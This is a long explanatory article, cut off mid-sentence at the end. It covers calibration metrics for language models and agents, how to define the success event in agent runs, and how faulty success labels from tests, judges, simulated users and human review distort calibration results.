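# Measuring honest uncertainty in free-text answers and agent tasks

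## Calibration when the answers are fixed, and what it takes for granted

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely turn out true, and likewise for the other probabilities she states. Much of the theory comes from meteorology. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong on any single day, so weather services needed a way to score a long series of forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed the score that most weather services still use.

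Machine-learning researchers later applied the same tools to classifiers, and then to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones. If each answer came with a reliable probability of being correct, readers would know which ones to check.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by an equation:

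Pr(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so no finite set of answers can show that the equation holds exactly, and every practical measure is an approximation. These measures are easiest to compute on a multiple-choice test.

### Ten answers, worked through

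Suppose a model takes a test of ten questions with four options each. For each question, it picks an option and gives a probability that its pick is right. It happens to use only three different probabilities across the test.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Success rate | Confidence minus success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | +0.40 |
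| 0.72 (mean) | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | +0.12 |

The bottom right figure is the signed gap, mean confidence minus success rate. It is positive, so the model is overconfident by 12 points. Real models have gaps of similar size. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) put six sets of questions to eleven models and found a mean confidence of 88% and a success rate of 79%. But overconfidence and underconfidence cancel in a signed gap. The same eleven models tended to be overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test and underconfident on science trivia, much as the imaginary model is underconfident at 0.9 and overconfident below it.

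Expected calibration error (ECE) keeps overconfidence at some confidence levels from cancelling underconfidence at others within a test. It groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the answers. With ten bins of equal width, the three confidence values fall into separate bins, and the ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.20.

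The ECE depends on the bins. With only two bins, divided at 0.5, the answers at 0.9 and 0.7 fall into one group with a mean confidence of 0.80 and a success rate of 0.75, and the ECE drops to 0.12 even though the answers haven't changed. Small samples also distort the ECE. Even if 0.4 were exactly the right probability for each of the last two questions, the model would get both wrong 36% of the time, and the ECE would still include a gap of 0.40 for them.

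The Brier score is calculated without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer at 0.9, 0.09 for a right answer at 0.7, 0.49 for a wrong answer at 0.7, and 0.16 for a wrong answer at 0.4. The squared differences for all ten answers add up to 1.52, so the score is 0.152.

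In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split this score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap across confidence levels, weighted by the share of answers at each level: 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.052. Despite the name, a high value is bad. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared differences between the success rate at each level and the overall rate of 0.60: 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.140. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate, or base rate: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240. Subtracting resolution from reliability and adding uncertainty gives back 0.152: 0.052 − 0.140 + 0.240.

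Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives the parts a more practical reading. The reliability term is exactly how much the Brier score falls when every confidence is replaced by the success rate observed at that level. Here, 0.9 becomes 1.0, 0.7 becomes 0.5 and 0.4 becomes 0, and the score falls to 0.100. With ten answers this would mostly be fitting noise, but with a few thousand past answers it is a sensible correction. It can't improve resolution, because, as the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out, statistical correction cannot make a forecaster better at telling likely cases from unlikely ones.

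In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show that when the split is computed from binned data, its three parts add up to the Brier score only if all the forecasts in each bin are equal. With the two-bin grouping above, the parts add up to 0.184. Adding two further terms for the variation inside the bins gives the correct score of 0.152.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The four successes at 0.9 rank above every failure, which contributes 16. Each of the two successes at 0.7 ranks above the two failures at 0.4 and ties with the two at 0.7, which adds 6 in total. The AUROC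 is therefore 22/24, or 0.92, where 0.5 would mean the ordering was no better than random. Halving every confidence would worsen the calibration without changing the AUROC.

### The forecaster who always gives the average

Now take a forecaster who knows only that the model gets 60% of such questions right, and who therefore attaches 0.6 to every answer.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
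|---|---|---|---|
| The model as it stands | 0.20 | 0.152 | 0.92 |
| The model with each confidence replaced by the observed success rate | 0 | 0.100 | 0.92 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated because six of its ten answers are right, as it predicted, but its confidence doesn't show which six. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about constant predictors in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Weather forecasters have long known that the climatological forecast, which repeats the historical frequency of rain every day, has the same problem. A low ECE by itself is therefore weak evidence that a confidence score is useful.

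The Brier score does penalise the constant forecaster, but it has a complication of its own, as a recent benchmark shows. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 models and ranked them by Brier score. Scores ran from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

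That comparison is stricter than it looks. The constant forecaster in the table is perfectly calibrated but still scores worse than 0.1875, because the uncertainty term is larger at a success rate of 60% than at 25%. So a Brier score somewhat above the guesser's need not mean bad calibration. The 0.367 does, because uncertainty can never exceed 0.25 and resolution can only lower the score, so at least 0.117 of it is reliability error.

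Even so, the Brier score has the advantage of giving a forecaster no reason to misreport her probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, reporting r gives an expected Brier score of 0.21 + (r − 0.7)², where lower is better. That is 0.21 for the honest report of 0.7, 0.25 for a report of 0.9, and 0.30 for a report of 1.

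If the penalty is the absolute difference between report and outcome instead of the squared difference, the incentive reverses. The honest report now receives an average penalty of 0.42, and the claim of certainty only 0.30. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, is strictly proper like the Brier score, but its penalty for a mistaken claim of certainty has no limit. ECE is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who knows which questions are easy can still get a perfect ECE by reporting 60% for all of them, if 60% of the answers are correct.

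### Where the confidence comes from

There are four main ways to get a confidence from a language model. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers all four and their many variants.

- Token probabilities. A model writes text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next one, so on a multiple-choice test the probability of the letter B can serve directly as the confidence in option B. Companies that sell access to their models often withhold these numbers.
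- Stated confidence. The prompt asks for a probability and the model writes one out, say "80%". This works with any model, but the number is itself generated text and can shift with the wording of the prompt.
- P(True). The tester shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads off the probability of "True".
- Agreement among samples. The tester puts the same question many times, with some randomness in the generation, and takes the share of the replies that agree. This needs no access to the model's internals, only a larger budget.

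The main early evidence that such numbers could be informative came from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. They mainly tested base models, which are trained only to continue text, ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The researchers showed the models each question with its lettered options, read the token probabilities of the letters, and compared them with how often the answers were correct. They used several large question sets, including MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects. The largest models were roughly calibrated. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

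The finding has held up fairly well for newer base models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10 on MMLU for six of them. The ECE was higher in all six after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.

The 2022 result depended a lot on the multiple-choice format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got markedly worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. They point out that a model can do well on the ordinary format by comparing a few concrete options, without judging whether any of them is correct on its own. They also thought it crucial that the model saw the options before answering. Otherwise it would split probability between "Washington" and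 "George Washington, the first US president", although both are the same right answer.

### What the list of options supplied

Much of the work people now give language models has no list of possible answers to choose from. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running a command, opening a file or querying a database, and using each result to choose its next action. A run is one complete attempt at a task, including all the agent's actions and observations. The terms vary. Anthropic calls the attempt a "trial" and its full record a "transcript" or "trajectory", while Lin and colleagues write a trajectory as a starting state followed by alternating actions and observations, and call the part up to a given step the "history". Runs can last dozens of steps, and forecasts made partway through need their own measures.

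A fixed list of options comes with a defined event, a probability for each option, and an answer key, none of which open-ended tasks provide.

On the ten-question test, a confidence of 0.7 could only mean a 70% chance that the chosen letter matched the key. If an agent reports 0.7 halfway through fixing a bug, the number might be the probability that its last change was correct, that the program works at that moment, or that the whole run will succeed, and these probabilities can be quite different.

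The multiple-choice list also contains every possible answer, so the probabilities of its four options add up to 1 and a tester can read all four. Free text allows any answer, so the probability of a correct one is spread over all its possible wordings, and a program or plan can be right in ways that nobody thought of beforehand.

The loss of the answer key is perhaps the most serious. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics, and compared its stated chances of resolving them with how many it resolved. An audit removed 13 of the questions. On the other 87, the mean stated chance was 0.617, but the model resolved only nine, a rate of 0.103. Its Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the score of about 0.093 that a constant forecast of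 10% would have received. Overconfidence that large would show up under almost any method of marking. But the researchers had to decide for themselves which conjectures were fair questions and what counted as resolving one, and in a couple of cases the computer-checked proofs assume some of the geometry.

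## Choosing the event that the probability refers to

Suppose a coding agent has at most 30 steps to fix a crash in a web shop, and the run succeeds if a set of hidden tests all pass at the end. After 12 steps, the agent has edited one function. It will next run its own check, which exposes any faulty patch. Someone asks how confident it is, and it answers "70%".

That number could refer to at least five events. The probabilities below are invented but consistent with each other, and they are frequencies over 100 bugs in which the agent has seen and done exactly the same things so far.

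| Event | Decision it informs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The last step was right: the edit is in the function that causes the crash | Whether to undo the step | 0.90 |
| This run will end in success, given its history | Whether to let the agent go on | 0.72 |
| The most common patch among ten samples is right | Whether to use that patch instead | 0.55 |
| A fresh run by the same agent would succeed | Whether to give this agent such tasks | 0.40 |
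| The patch now in the file is right | Whether to accept it as it stands | 0.30 |

The edit is in the right function in 90 of the 100 cases, and in 30 of those the patch already works. In the other 60 the check fails, and the agent then repairs the patch 70% of the time, which adds 42 successes. The agent never recovers when the edit is in the wrong function, so the total is 72 successes. A fresh run finds the right function only half the time. When it does, it succeeds 80% of the time, the same rate as this run (72 of 90), so its overall chance of success is 0.40.

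For the remaining row, a tester has the agent write ten patches from the same point and groups them by what they do. Six do the same thing, but the agent happened to apply one of the other four. The semantic confidence is the share of patches in the group of six, or 0.6. It need not equal the rate at which that group's version is right, which is 0.55 (55 of the 100 cases).

An answer of 70% is therefore nearly perfect as a forecast for the run and 40 points too high for the patch. A tester who asks about one of these events and scores the answer against another will report false miscalibration or miss real miscalibration. The order of the rows can also change, since an agent that often breaks working code could be less likely to finish well than to have a good patch now. For a single step, the tester also has to choose what "right" means, which could be that the step was in the correct place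 or that it left the task solvable.

### One fresh run or several

In *Blind Spots* (2026), each model estimated its chance of solving a computer terminal task in a fresh run. It saw only the task description and had not yet taken any action. All the models were overconfident.

Even this event doesn't specify how many attempts count. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes success in one attempt, success with retries and success in every attempt. If each run has a 0.40 chance of fixing the imaginary bug, the probability that at least one of five independent fresh runs succeeds is 0.92, and the probability that all five succeed is 0.01.

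*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports all three for agents run ten times on each issue in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. One agent, built on the coding model DeepSWE-preview, solved an average of 34.4% of the issues in a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. If every issue had the same 34.4% chance of being solved, it would have solved about 88% at least once and 0.5% all five times. The chance of success must therefore vary widely between issues, so the agent's average is a poor guide to its chance on any particular issue.

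### The success probability given the history

The forecast for a run has a precise target. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, write it as

q_t = P(Y = 1 | history up to step t)

where Y is 1 if the run ends in success and 0 if it fails. This is not the agent's stated confidence, which may be far from it. It is the chance of success over everything that the history leaves open, including the agent's later choices and the replies of its tools.

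The agent's policy, the rule by which it picks each action, is part of the definition. In the bug example, with the same history, q_12 would rise from 0.72 to 0.84 if a stronger model took over at step 12 and repaired 90% of the faulty patches in the right function. It would instead fall to 0.30 if the limit were 13 steps rather than 30, because there would be no time for repairs.

Real agents show differences this large from the first step. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the coding model Devstral-2 in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and pass back the results. It solved 63.5% of the issues in one and 34.9% in the other. Temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, also mattered for DeepSWE-preview. It solved 31.4% of the issues at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0 in the same scaffold. Devstral-2 scored about the same at both temperatures they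 tried.

A question about success should name its conditions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models a budget of 70 tool calls and asked after each call for the probability of succeeding before the budget ran out. Once a model had submitted its work, they asked for the probability that the finished answer was correct, which is a different event.

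The probability q_t can fall as the agent works. Suppose the agent runs its check. In 30 of the 100 cases the patch works and q_13 is 1. In the other 70 the check fails, but 42 of those runs still end in success, so q_13 is 0.60. The average of the two values, weighted by how often they occur, is 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.72, the value before the check. q_t can change with each new piece of evidence, but its expected next value always equals its present value, which makes it a martingale. A drop from 0.72 to 0.60 therefore doesn't mean the earlier forecast was wrong. But if an agent's forecasts reliably rise as it works, whatever the outcome, they can't all be honest.

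To estimate q_t, a tester can save the state after step t, restart the agent from it many times under the same conditions, and count the successes. A precise estimate takes many runs. If the true rate is 0.72, the standard error is 14 percentage points with ten restarts and still 4.5 with 100. The tester also has to restore the files, the database and the conversation exactly, which is impossible once an agent has, say, emailed a customer.

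Raghu and colleagues tried restarts on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. They took 100 runs that had hit the step limit without finishing and continued each one up to ten times, getting at least five usable continuations for 87 of them. On average 24% of the continuations succeeded, but results varied widely between runs, with 67.8% never succeeding and 23.0% succeeding more than half the time. If the event is "success within the limit", all 87 runs had already failed, but if it is "success if allowed to go on", about a fifth were likely to succeed. Some of the runs that never succeeded may still have had some chance of success, because a run with a true chance of 10% would fail nine times in a row 39% of the time.

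Restarting also holds fixed some facts that the history leaves open, such as whether the patch in the saved file works. In the bug example, restarts would succeed every time in the 30 cases where the patch works, 70% of the time in the 60 where it is faulty but in the right function, and never in the other 10. The success rate is 0.72 only when averaged over all 100 cases, so ten successes in ten restarts on one bug would not show that a forecast of 0.72 was too low. Testing a forecast requires many comparable cases.

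### Where a run's uncertainty comes from

The success probability does not show where the doubt comes from. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a formulation that separates the sources. In this model, a run starts with a task and a user's request. At each step the agent draws an action from a distribution that depends on the current state and the last observation. The action and the state then determine the distribution of the next observation, such as a test result or a user's reply. A fixed rule updates the state, which consists of the log of the interaction and a database that the agent can see only through its tools.

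If U stands for uncertainty, the total for a run is

U(run) = U(task and request) + the sum over all steps of [U(action | state and last observation) + U(observation | action and state)]

U is usually entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability, measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2. Entropies of successive events add in this way by the chain rule. Suppose a bug report has two equally likely readings, the agent then picks one of four edits with equal probability, and a test passes with probability 0.30. The three entropies are 1, 2 and 0.88 bits, for a total of 3.88 bits.

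Older methods leave out parts of this formulation. With a single question and answer, it reduces to the request and one action, and most studies measure only the uncertainty of the answer given the question. For agents, observations add a difficulty because they come from outside the model. In customer-service tasks where a second language model played the user, Oh and colleagues used the agent's model to estimate how predictable the user's messages were. These estimates differed markedly from the ones based on the second model's own probabilities.

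The total is not a probability of success. If an agent is equally likely to choose any of four edits that would all fix the bug, its choice adds 2 bits to the total but no risk of failure, while an agent that always makes the same wrong edit adds no bits. Oh and colleagues list this as an open problem. Entropy also can't be negative, so the total never falls during a run, even when the agent asks a question that clears up the request. They sketch a variant in which well-grounded information-seeking actions reduce the total by the amount of information the reply reveals about the request.

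In their own test, simple versions predicted success poorly. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, they averaged the uncertainty of two agents' actions over each run. The AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones was between 0.47 and 0.66. Averages of stated confidence did little better, at 0.52 to 0.69. But in the prompt, the researchers asked for the probability that the "current response/action is correct", and they then scored the average against the success of the whole run. That change of event may explain part of the weak result.

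### Ambiguity and ignorance

Two agents can have the same chance of success and need quite different help. Suppose a bug report says that prices "should be rounded" but not whether up or to the nearest cent. Nothing in the code settles it. In another task the request is clear, but the agent doesn't know whether a payment library expects amounts in cents or in euros. The user has no idea, and the documentation has the answer. These invented figures give the chance of success after each possible next action:

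| Source of the doubt | Guess and go on | Ask the user | Read the documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Unknown fact | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Researchers usually call uncertainty aleatoric when it lies in the data or the task and more knowledge won't remove it, and epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model should ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and should look up a fact it doesn't know or hand the task to someone else.

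Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, doubt that the two technical terms can express this distinction. Suppose a learner has narrowed a coin down to two possibilities, always heads or always tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible when measured by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, but close to zero when measured by how many remain. Estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty also tend to be correlated. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues that found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods.

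Agents further blur the line between reducible and irreducible doubt because they can ask questions. The doubt about rounding is irreducible if the agent has only the words of the bug report. It becomes reducible once the agent can ask the user, and irreducible again if the user doesn't reply. The table's distinction between doubts that a user can settle and doubts that a document or a test can settle still holds, but even this can be hard to apply. Kirchhof and colleagues separate an unclear task, which the user can usually explain, from missing context, which the user may not know either.

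### Whether one number can suffice

From this, Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that an agent that works with people should report more than one or two numbers. They think it should describe the possibilities it is weighing, why it can't decide between them and what information would help. Oh and colleagues object on similar grounds to judging uncertainty only by how well it predicts final failure. But Kirchhof and colleagues accept that calibrated numbers are better when the recipient is another program, which can compare a number with a threshold more easily than it can interpret a paragraph.

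*Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) argues firmly for putting explicit probabilities in the controller, the software that decides which model or tool to call next. The language model can remain an ordinary text generator. The controller uses each message as evidence to update its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

Their coding example needs only one probability, that the current code passes all its tests. A second model might review the patch with a 0.30 chance of being right and approve it. If that reviewer has approved 80% of good patches and 40% of bad ones in the past, its approval doubles the odds and raises the probability to 0.46. A second approval from the same reviewer would raise it to 0.63 if the two were independent, but both probably reflect the same blind spots. Papamarkou and colleagues therefore give each source a weight that can reduce its effect on the odds.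 The controller requests another opinion only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

In Lin and colleagues' other example, diagnosing an outage, the controller needs more than a single success probability, so it keeps one for each possible cause, such as a memory leak or a change in an outside service. The whole design is still a proposal, and they found no agent system that implements it among the 120 core papers in their survey.

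There is still a strong case for the single success probability. Ambiguity, ignorance and faulty tools all lower it to the extent that they threaten the outcome, but variety among correct patches doesn't. One outcome label per run is enough to score it. Raghu and colleagues prove that if each step is scored with a strictly proper score, a forecaster gets the best expected value for the weighted sum only by reporting q_t at every step. Written explanations are much harder to check, and Kirchhof and colleagues themselves call for benchmarks and metrics to evaluate them.

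The probability that a run will fail doesn't alone determine how to respond. Lin and colleagues compare two runs with the same risk of failure. In one, the agent may open the wrong file, and in the other it may email the wrong person. Only the second mistake is hard to undo. The paper defines the advantage of an intervention as the expected value of the outcome with the intervention minus the expected value if the run continues without it.

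That definition removes much of the disagreement. Because q_t depends on what the agent does next, each column of the rounding and payment table gives the probability of success under a different next action. A single probability is enough to test calibration or trigger a review. An agent choosing between asking and looking something up needs a probability for each option, and it also needs to know how bad delays and mistakes would be. A person who has to take over the task will usually want the reasons as well.

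All of this assumes that a run either succeeds or fails, and Raghu and colleagues limit their proofs to that case. If a patch stops the crash but makes the page twice as slow, the evaluator has to either give partial credit or decide whether it counts as a success.

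## Deciding whether an open-ended answer or task succeeded

If the hidden tests check only for the crash, the slow patch will pass them, but the shop's maintainer might still reject it. The evaluator's verdict, right or wrong, is the run's outcome label. Every measure of calibration compares confidence with that label, so wrong labels can make an honest forecaster look miscalibrated.

Evaluators mostly label open-ended work in one of six ways, and all six can go wrong in both directions.

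| Kind of label | A failure it may accept | A success it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| String match | A wrong answer that shares most of its words with the reference | A right answer in different words |
| Language-model judge | A convincing answer with one wrong fact | A right answer unlike the reference |
| Unit tests | A patch that fails on an input nobody tested | A working patch without a function name that the tests use |
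| Check of the final database | The right refund, after the agent told the customer the wrong amount | A different refund that the customer preferred |
| Rubric | An answer that collects minor points and misses the main one | A good answer that omits an unnecessary item |
| Human review | A bug that the reviewer overlooks | A working patch in a style the reviewer dislikes |

### Word overlap and language-model judges

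Correct answers rarely match a reference word for word, so evaluators often give credit for overlap. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. Dividing the length of that series by the length of the answer gives precision, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall. The usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, and many evaluators count 0.5 or more as correct.

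Word-overlap F1 can score a wrong answer higher than a right one. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.29. If the reference is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Lyon", five of the six words match and F1 is 0.83. Any threshold low enough to accept the first answer also accepts the second.

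Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared automatic checks with human labels for 450 short factual answers, each rated by four people. Language-model judges agreed best with the raters. Most measures of word overlap or text similarity agreed poorly, and the best threshold for counting an answer as correct changed with the dataset and with how wordy the answers were. Scoring recall alone removes the penalty for long answers, but then a model can list several candidates and get credit if one is right.

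*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports a cruder fault in the standard code for BLEU, another overlap measure. The code returns zero if either text has fewer than four words, and most reference answers in the datasets the paper used had only one or two.

Exact matching also rejects correct programs. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, cite a study of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct. The code in 45 of these patches differed from the developer's own fix, so exact matching would have rejected about a quarter of them.

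A language-model judge usually sees the question, the reference and the answer, and replies yes or no. The raters in the study by Santilli and colleagues had much the same task. They were told to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so the agreement is not evidence about cases where the reference itself is wrong. Judges also have trouble when the reference is only one of many good answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested judges on a set of constrained writing tasks that a program can check exactly. Only the largest judge models, with a specially adapted prompt, came close to the correct ranking of confidence methods.

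In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) measured judges' error rates on a harder question, whether the tests for a software task would reject some reasonable correct fix. They used 206 tasks for which earlier human reviews and agent results had settled the answer. GPT-6.1 Sol caught 94% of the tasks with overly strict tests but wrongly flagged 18% of the good ones. Requiring Claude Opus 5.5 to agree lowered these figures to 89% and 4%. On a separate set of 138 tasks, running the same prompt again changed six of the joint verdicts, and switching to a one-paragraph prompt reduced the detection rate from 81% to 72%. An error rate measured for one judge therefore may not hold for another model, prompt or type of task.

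### Software tests

The best-studied labels for agents come from SWE-bench Verified, where the tests for each issue come from the human fix. These tests were written to confirm that one patch, and when they are used to evaluate other patches, they accept some incorrect ones and reject some correct ones.

According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something those files don't cover. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, had language models write plausible but wrong patches, and then write new tests to catch the ones that passed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of the 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the code has to convert a database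 password to text, but the original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

That 20% is the share of passing patches that are wrong. To correct a calibration result, an evaluator needs the share of wrong patches that pass, which can be quite different. Thirty agents attempted 500 tasks each, for a total of 15,000 attempts, and 3,959 of those failed the original tests. If all of those were real failures, adding the 2,184 wrong patches that passed gives 6,143 wrong patches, of which the tests accepted 36%. The share would be higher if some of the 3,959 were correct, and lower if the new tests are too strict.

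Some of the 3,959 were probably correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the task description didn't mention. The remaining flawed tasks had other problems. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a working patch that uses another name fails. OpenAI chose these tasks because they were hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of its 500.

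Aggarwal and Hu ran their two judges on every task and flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified. They also flagged 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. To check the flags, they had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict tests, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed. Some of these patches may still be wrong, because a looser test can also let wrong patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

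On SWE-bench Verified, the stronger tests lower the agents' scores by an average of 14.6 points, while the looser ones would raise them by 7 to 12. These errors could offset each other, leaving an agent's overall score nearly right even if many of its runs are mislabeled. They cancel less in a calibration test, because wrong acceptances mostly affect runs with low confidence and wrong rejections mostly affect runs with high confidence.

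SWE-bench Pro has similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task in which the tests require an "is not one of" operator to behave like "is one of", so a correct program fails. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports error rates that the company Datacurve measured by having a language model judge the patches. SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. For Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE (unrelated to the coding model DeepSWE-preview), the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve has an interest in that comparison, but the difference has a plausible explanation. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, DeepSWE's hand-written checkers look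 at what a program does and don't require a specific implementation.

### Database checks and simulated users

When a task has lasting effects, such as changing a flight booking, an evaluator can compare the final database with the expected one, whatever steps the agent took. But if the right decision is to refuse a refund, the database should stay as it was, and an agent that does nothing will pass. To catch such an agent, the evaluator can require certain actions, but this may fail another agent that didn't need one of them. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tests agents on τ²-bench and another tool-use benchmark, where the success labels depend on checks of the final state, the agent's responses or its required actions.

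The language model that plays the customer in τ²-bench can also make mistakes that change the label. A careful agent may refund the wrong order if the customer gives the wrong order number, and a weak agent may succeed if the customer reveals too much. Bouchard and Chauhan used a single model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the customer and set its temperature to 0 to reduce random variation. This makes the labels more repeatable, but if the simulated customer misreads its instructions, it will tend to repeat the mistake in every run.

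Suppose the simulated customer spoils one in ten runs that would have succeeded with a real one. An honest forecast of 90% for real customers will appear as 81%. If the event is success with this particular simulated customer, 81% is the correct probability and the agent should have allowed for it. If the event is success with real customers, the labels are wrong. (Runs cut off by a step limit raise the same question.)

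The evaluator can estimate the size of the problem by reading a sample of conversations alongside the customer's hidden instructions, and by repeating some tasks with a different model as the customer. The sample should include successes as well as failures, because removing only the failures that the customer caused would make the agent look better than it is.

### Human review and partial credit

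People can notice things that no test covers, but they also apply their own standards. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three software projects review 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divides each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

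Many of the rejections were for code quality, so an honest estimate of a patch's chance of passing the tests could be far above its chance of being accepted. The 68% baseline is also uncertain by about 13 points either way because it is based on 47 patches, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The maintainers found only one issue where the tests rejected a patch worth accepting, which seems to conflict with the results from OpenAI and from Aggarwal and Hu. But one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and a maintainer may reject a patch that fixes the issue in an ugly way.

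The maintainers also rated progress from 0 to 100%. The human patches averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them scored at least 80%, but the maintainers would have accepted only 68% of them. Much of their disagreement with the original decisions was therefore about the last few improvements.

Such ratings allow partial credit, but they change what a forecast means. If a forecaster reports r, the score is y (between 0 and 1), and the penalty is (r − y)², then the best report is the expected value of y. An agent that always scores 0.7 and an agent that scores 1 in 70% of runs and 0 in the rest should both report 0.7. If success means a score of at least 0.8, the first agent's chance of success is 0, while the second's is still 0.7. An evaluator who wants probabilities of success therefore has to choose the cut-off before looking at the forecasts. Otherwise, she should ask for expected scores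 and label them as expected scores.

### What label errors do to a calibration result

Suppose a checker accepts 15% of failures and rejects 5% of successes. If a group of runs has a true success rate q, the rate that the evaluator observes is

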